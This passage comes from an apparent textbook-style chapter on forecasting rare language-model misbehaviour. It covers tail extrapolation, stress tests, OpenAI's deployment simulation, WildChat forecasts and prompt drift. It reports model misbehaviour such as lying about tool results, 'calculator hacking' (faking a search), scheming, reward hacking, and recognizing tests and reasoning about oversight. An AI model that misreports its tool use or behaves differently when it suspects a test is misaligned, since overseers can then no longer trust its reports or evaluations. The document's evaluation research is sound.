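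On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose we estimate from the evaluation that the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log p has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

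Small errors in the line cause large errors in the forecast. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows a distribution from one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which log S is nearly straight at high scores. They chose it by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and they present the analogy as intuition, not proof.

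To test the method, they used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four versions of Claude, they then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

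The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both overall figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The straight line still did better than a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The normal distribution's forecasts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

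Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that this was a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, which takes a lot of compute to estimate by sampling. In a smaller test that sampled answers, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this test covered only one model and topics where the behaviour wasn't already common.

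### When extrapolation fails

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it on queries from different distributions, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. A forecast also depends on only ten scores. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation sets, and far smaller than the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

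In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a less favourable result on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The score was based on the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the prompts had been split randomly between evaluation and deployment.

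Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method can fail in this way even when P and Q are identical. If some kind of input is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the evaluation set, the line describes only the other inputs. In the running example, extrapolating from the highest values for A and B would give no information about C. The queries in Jones and colleagues' test were probably more alike, because a single set of instructions produced all the queries on each topic. That may partly explain why the line worked better there.

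The line can also be wrong if the tail is curved. It underestimates the worst case when extreme values grow faster than the line predicts. An evaluator could apply the same approach to s(x), but would have to find a scale on which its largest values fall on a straight line. Ten points are too few to check this properly.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, yet have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Evidence that P is close to Q may therefore support an estimate of the average but not a forecast of the maximum.

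Their own solution is to fine-tune the model until its worst cases become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error about threefold on the toxic prompts, but it does not help someone who needs to evaluate a model as it is.

### Stress tests

Another approach is to search for extreme cases while tracking how rare each one is. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this by generating prompts from a random distribution, keeping the ones that produce the most severe behaviour, creating variations that are at least as severe, and repeating. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the prompts after two rounds pass the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The paper tests twelve models for excessively long answers, and the ten open-weight ones for repetitive answers too. The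 method needed as few as 200 evaluations.

These probabilities apply only to the artificial distribution of prompts built from another language model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates varied substantially when they changed that distribution, and they caution against treating the estimates as the frequency of the behaviour in deployment.

Jones and colleagues point out that optimizing prompts can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A stress set should therefore combine several kinds of input, such as past failures, unusual formats and languages, inputs found by search, and inputs that activate the neurons and experts the main dataset leaves unused.

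Evaluators should report the stress results separately from the average. Suppose an evaluator adds 200 difficult inputs with an average sensitivity of 1.5 nats to 1,000 ordinary ones with an average of 0.029. The combined average is 0.274 nats, which depends mainly on how many difficult inputs the evaluator chose to include. It is more useful to report 0.029 for the dataset, 1.5 for the stress set, and the highest value found, with a description of the input that produced it.

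If the evaluator later learns that inputs like those in the stress set make up 0.1% of deployment, those inputs would contribute about 0.0015 nats to the deployment average. Until then, the highest value can serve as s_high in the earlier rule for choosing a sample size, though the true worst case could be higher.

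## Testing the estimate against real use

The strongest check on an estimate is to predict from the dataset how the model's behaviour will change, then measure the change on real inputs after release. The evaluator has to record the prediction before measuring because an evaluation involves many choices, such as which behaviours to count and how to grade them. Someone who already knows the outcome can easily favour the choices that make the prediction look accurate.

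In the running example, the evaluator would record the plain dataset average of 0.029 nats and the reweighted average of 0.085. A random sample of 1,000 deployment inputs would typically give about 0.085 ± 0.011, which would rule out the plain average.

In the tests described here, the developer replaces one version of a model with the next, which is a much larger change than rounding or light pruning. The tests also measure how often the model misbehaves, not the KL divergence, so changes on individual inputs can cancel out. The evidence therefore applies directly to large parameter changes and only indirectly to small ones. For small changes, it is most relevant to whether past conversations can stand in for future ones, which any evaluator has to consider.

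### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested four GPT-5-series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). In their method, deployment simulation, a new model answers messages that people sent to the previous model.

Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking checks each reply for a fixed list of misbehaviours, and the share of replies showing each misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations. Q is the mix of conversations with the old model, and P is the mix with the new one.

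The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates measured in these conversations describe only part of deployment.

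For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and most of the other nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between versions, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

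The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. For the other two releases, the researchers made the comparison in retrospect. The two methods disagreed on only five cases, three of which involved extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the selected extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. Without the extremism cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the selected prompts score 7 out of 10.

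The extremism results rest on very few examples. GPT-5.1's real rate was 2.0 per 100,000 replies, or about four in a sample of 200,000. The results still illustrate how a set of difficult prompts can stop being informative once every model passes it.

An evaluator also can't know before release which rates will change by at least 1.5-fold. Across all 27 comparisons of disallowed content, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the selected prompts were right in 16.

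### Predicting the size of change

Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast of 15 per 100,000 would typically correspond to an actual rate of about 10 or 22.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound because the categories differ so much in frequency that even a crude forecast would correlate well with the outcome. For example, one could assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. In the published GPT-5.4 results, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this assumption, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

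The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

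Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate of this behavior roughly tripled, but the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, far below even the old rate.

For the formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count. If K of N real replies showed the misbehaviour, the score is

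−(1/N) · [ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ],

and lower is better. The amount by which a forecast exceeds the best possible score equals the KL divergence between the actual and predicted rates. The measure gives more weight to common behaviours, so the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts cost more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. A test of whether it was better overall gave a p-value of 0.66, which doesn't support that claim. But the average depends heavily on a few categories. Leaving out only the fabricated facts category would make the simulation better on average, and leaving out only the category for lying about tools would make it look much worse.

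The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. However, this comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong in those categories.

Williams and colleagues' experience shows why it matters to register forecasts early. They registered theirs publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then found two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

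| Analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections seem justified, but the final p-value of 0.047 against the selected prompts is no longer a clean confirmation, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

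### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Let r_old be its rate of misbehaviour on GPT-5.2's conversations and r_new its rate on its own, both in the simulation. Then

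forecast / actual rate = (r_old / r_new) × (r_new / actual rate).

The ratio r_old/r_new measures the effect of the shift in inputs, because only the conversations differ. The ratio of r_new to the actual rate measures the effect of the simulated environment, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same. The two errors can cancel, so if the old conversations doubled the rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would match the actual rate by chance.

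The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their use of different software from the live service to generate replies, which they have since fixed.

This is encouraging for anyone who relies on past inputs, but changing inputs could have more than a 2.5-fold effect, because both r_old and r_new come from the imperfect simulation. If the simulated browser suppressed calculator hacking in every conversation, both rates would be low, and their ratio could fail to show a real shift.

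An evaluator can look for environment errors before release by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing the simulated rate with the known real rate. The evaluator could then adjust the new model's forecast by multiplying the known rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the current model's. For harassment, this would give 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But across the nine categories of disallowed content for which the paper gives all the necessary figures, the typical error would fall only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

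For small parameter changes, both versions of the model would run in the same environment, so some of the environment's errors should cancel. Users also have little reason to write differently to a model whose weights have only been rounded. But the change in behaviour would also be smaller, so the remaining errors could still hide it.

The environment is harder to reproduce when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools that read files, run code or contact other services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

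To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the tool simulator had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only network services.

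A simulated session can look real and still lead to different behaviour, so comparing simulated and real misbehaviour rates is a better test. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the two rates were similar ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI).

### New and rare misbehaviour

Counting known misbehaviours can't reveal new ones, so Williams and colleagues also had an automated audit search the simulated replies for unfamiliar problems. In retrospect, the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 reached users. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

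For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. This limit is higher than the rule of three would give because they assumed the audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour this common, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

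This calculation assumes that the audit finds everything that appears at least ten times, and one past success isn't enough to establish that. Even if it does, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure much rarer behaviours, those that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Few evaluators have access to ChatGPT's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). WildChat's contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations.

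Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with estimates from about 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

The forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude) 95% of the time. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The forecasts were precise enough to tell a very common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling.

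Typical errors were smaller. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The dataset average in the running example is too low by a factor of 2.9, which is a larger error than the average for forecasts from two-year-old public data.

WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

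The forecasts were much worse for six categories linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. But they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six. By that measure, the agentic errors could average at most about 4.5-fold, so the figure of 37 must come from a different calculation, perhaps one dominated by a few near-zero rates.

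The direction of the result is still credible. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Reweighting can't turn such conversations into long sessions with tools. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is less common than in OpenAI's coding product, so the test may understate the problem for coding agents.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge whether the model knew it was unsure, the error roughly tripled.

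### How often models recognize a test

Replaying real conversations also removes most of the signs that a prompt is part of a test. Burnat and Davidson's pilot measured how an explicit test label changes a model's answers. Williams and colleagues studied unlabeled data and measured how recognizable different kinds are as tests.

The researchers showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people oversee it. The table gives the percentage of conversations in each case.

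| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

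The simulation is far closer to real use than any of the standard tests. But GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test about 54 times in 299,000 real conversations and 21 times in 300,000 simulated ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. The simulation used GPT-5.2's own past conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how a different model would react to them.

The pooled figures for scheming combine tests with very different results. Almost all of GPT-5.2's mentions of an alignment test came from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 examples. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test.

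Recognizing a test doesn't always affect a model's behaviour. The classifier identified nearly every AIME problem as a test, often from obvious clues such as the exam format, yet GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about oversight while solving these problems. Another model rated from 0 to 100 how much such reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The average rating was 73 for reward-hacking tests, 0.25 for AIME and 0.08 for real conversations. Recognition is therefore a much greater threat to sensitivity measurements for safety behaviour than to those for mathematics.

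### Drift in prompts and scores

Even a perfect sample of real inputs becomes outdated. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with LENS, a framework for comparing prompts across times, user groups and places. They used English-language prompts from WildChat.

They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models. In 192 pairings, they then gave prompts from one set to a model trained on another set and to a model trained on prompts that matched the test. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They also used MAUVE to measure how similar the two sets of prompts were. MAUVE scores run from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat.

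| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to matched model | Beat matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

In Seegmiller and Preum's study, the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of their head-to-head comparisons, which mostly reflects differences in users and location. The disadvantage from older data was only seven percentage points, though it tended to grow with the gap in time.

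The experiment tests outdated training data, not outdated test sets. Its results for users and locations are also surprisingly lopsided for models that share a base. This may be partly because the recorded answers came from several OpenAI models, so the groups' data could differ in answer quality as well as in prompts.

Similarity between prompts is a poor substitute for measuring the model. Measured by MAUVE, prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different times, yet the losses across user groups were about twice as high. Even when new prompts resemble the old ones, an evaluator still needs to recompute s(x) on some of the new ones.

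Thomas and colleagues studied ageing test sets. They predicted a model's score for the coming year with an average error of 2.0 percentage points when they used only the latest year's score, compared with 3.1 when they used the average over all earlier years. Pooling old and new data also preserved outdated rankings. In classifying scientific papers, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest pooled average in all 11 years tested, although a version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them.

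Scores became outdated much faster on some datasets than on others. Thomas and colleagues also analysed LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems sorted by release date. When they predicted one month's score from the previous month's, the error was 8.2 points, compared with 18.7 points when they used a score twelve months old. On the ten other datasets with monthly dates, even the 90th-percentile error rose by only 2.5 points over four years.

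Real traffic can change quickly. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the hidden instructions and other settings during each deployment, so the weekly variation doesn't come only from changes in what users wrote.

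### Independent checks

All the evidence on deployment simulation comes from OpenAI, which built the models, chose the categories, ran the graders and collected the outcomes. The public registration lets outsiders confirm what OpenAI forecast and when, but nobody outside the company can check the real rates. Williams and colleagues published a failed hypothesis and their own errors, which makes the results more credible, but the results still need independent replication.

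No independent replication appears to exist as of October 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the study without testing it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report, again estimates rates of disallowed content on production-like traffic, but OpenAI also produced the original study.

The WildChat experiment comes closest to being repeatable by others. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag replies it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Agreement between two artificial tests doesn't show that either matches real use, and no company provided deployment rates for comparison. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from its developer,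 OpenAI. The ranking was almost the same with o3, another OpenAI model, as the judge.

A second developer could settle much of this by publishing forecasts for its own models and letting an outside auditor measure the outcomes.

### When to renew the dataset

Neither set of studies gives a fixed interval. Thomas and colleagues suggest renewing a test set when its scores become outdated rather than on a schedule. This requires regular checks, which can be much smaller than a full evaluation.

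In the running example, if kind C's share rose by one percentage point and A's fell by the same amount, the deployment average would rise by 0.0059 nats, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.005 used earlier to choose a sample size. Measuring C's share to within one point takes about 3,500 deployment inputs, but the evaluator only has to sort them into kinds. The evaluator should also compute s(x) on a few dozen new inputs of each kind, with more for C, in case the inputs within a kind have changed.

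A monthly check seems reasonable for a chatbot or coding assistant, and a yearly check is probably enough for tasks whose inputs change more slowly. A new tool, a launch in another country or a new group of customers calls for an immediate check, because it can change the inputs suddenly. If only the shares of each kind of input have changed, the evaluator can update the weights and keep the old measurements. If the average sensitivity within a kind has changed by more than sampling error, or a new kind has appeared, the evaluator needs to add new examples to the dataset.

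A renewed dataset can keep old examples but give them less weight. In Thomas and colleagues' monthly data, predictions from the latest month alone had an average error of 1.7 points. A weighted average that favoured recent months reduced the error to 1.4, probably because a single month's score is noisier. On LiveCodeBench, where performance changed faster, the latest month alone did slightly better than the weighted average. The evaluator can choose how quickly to reduce the weight of old examples by testing on past data which rate would have best predicted the following months.
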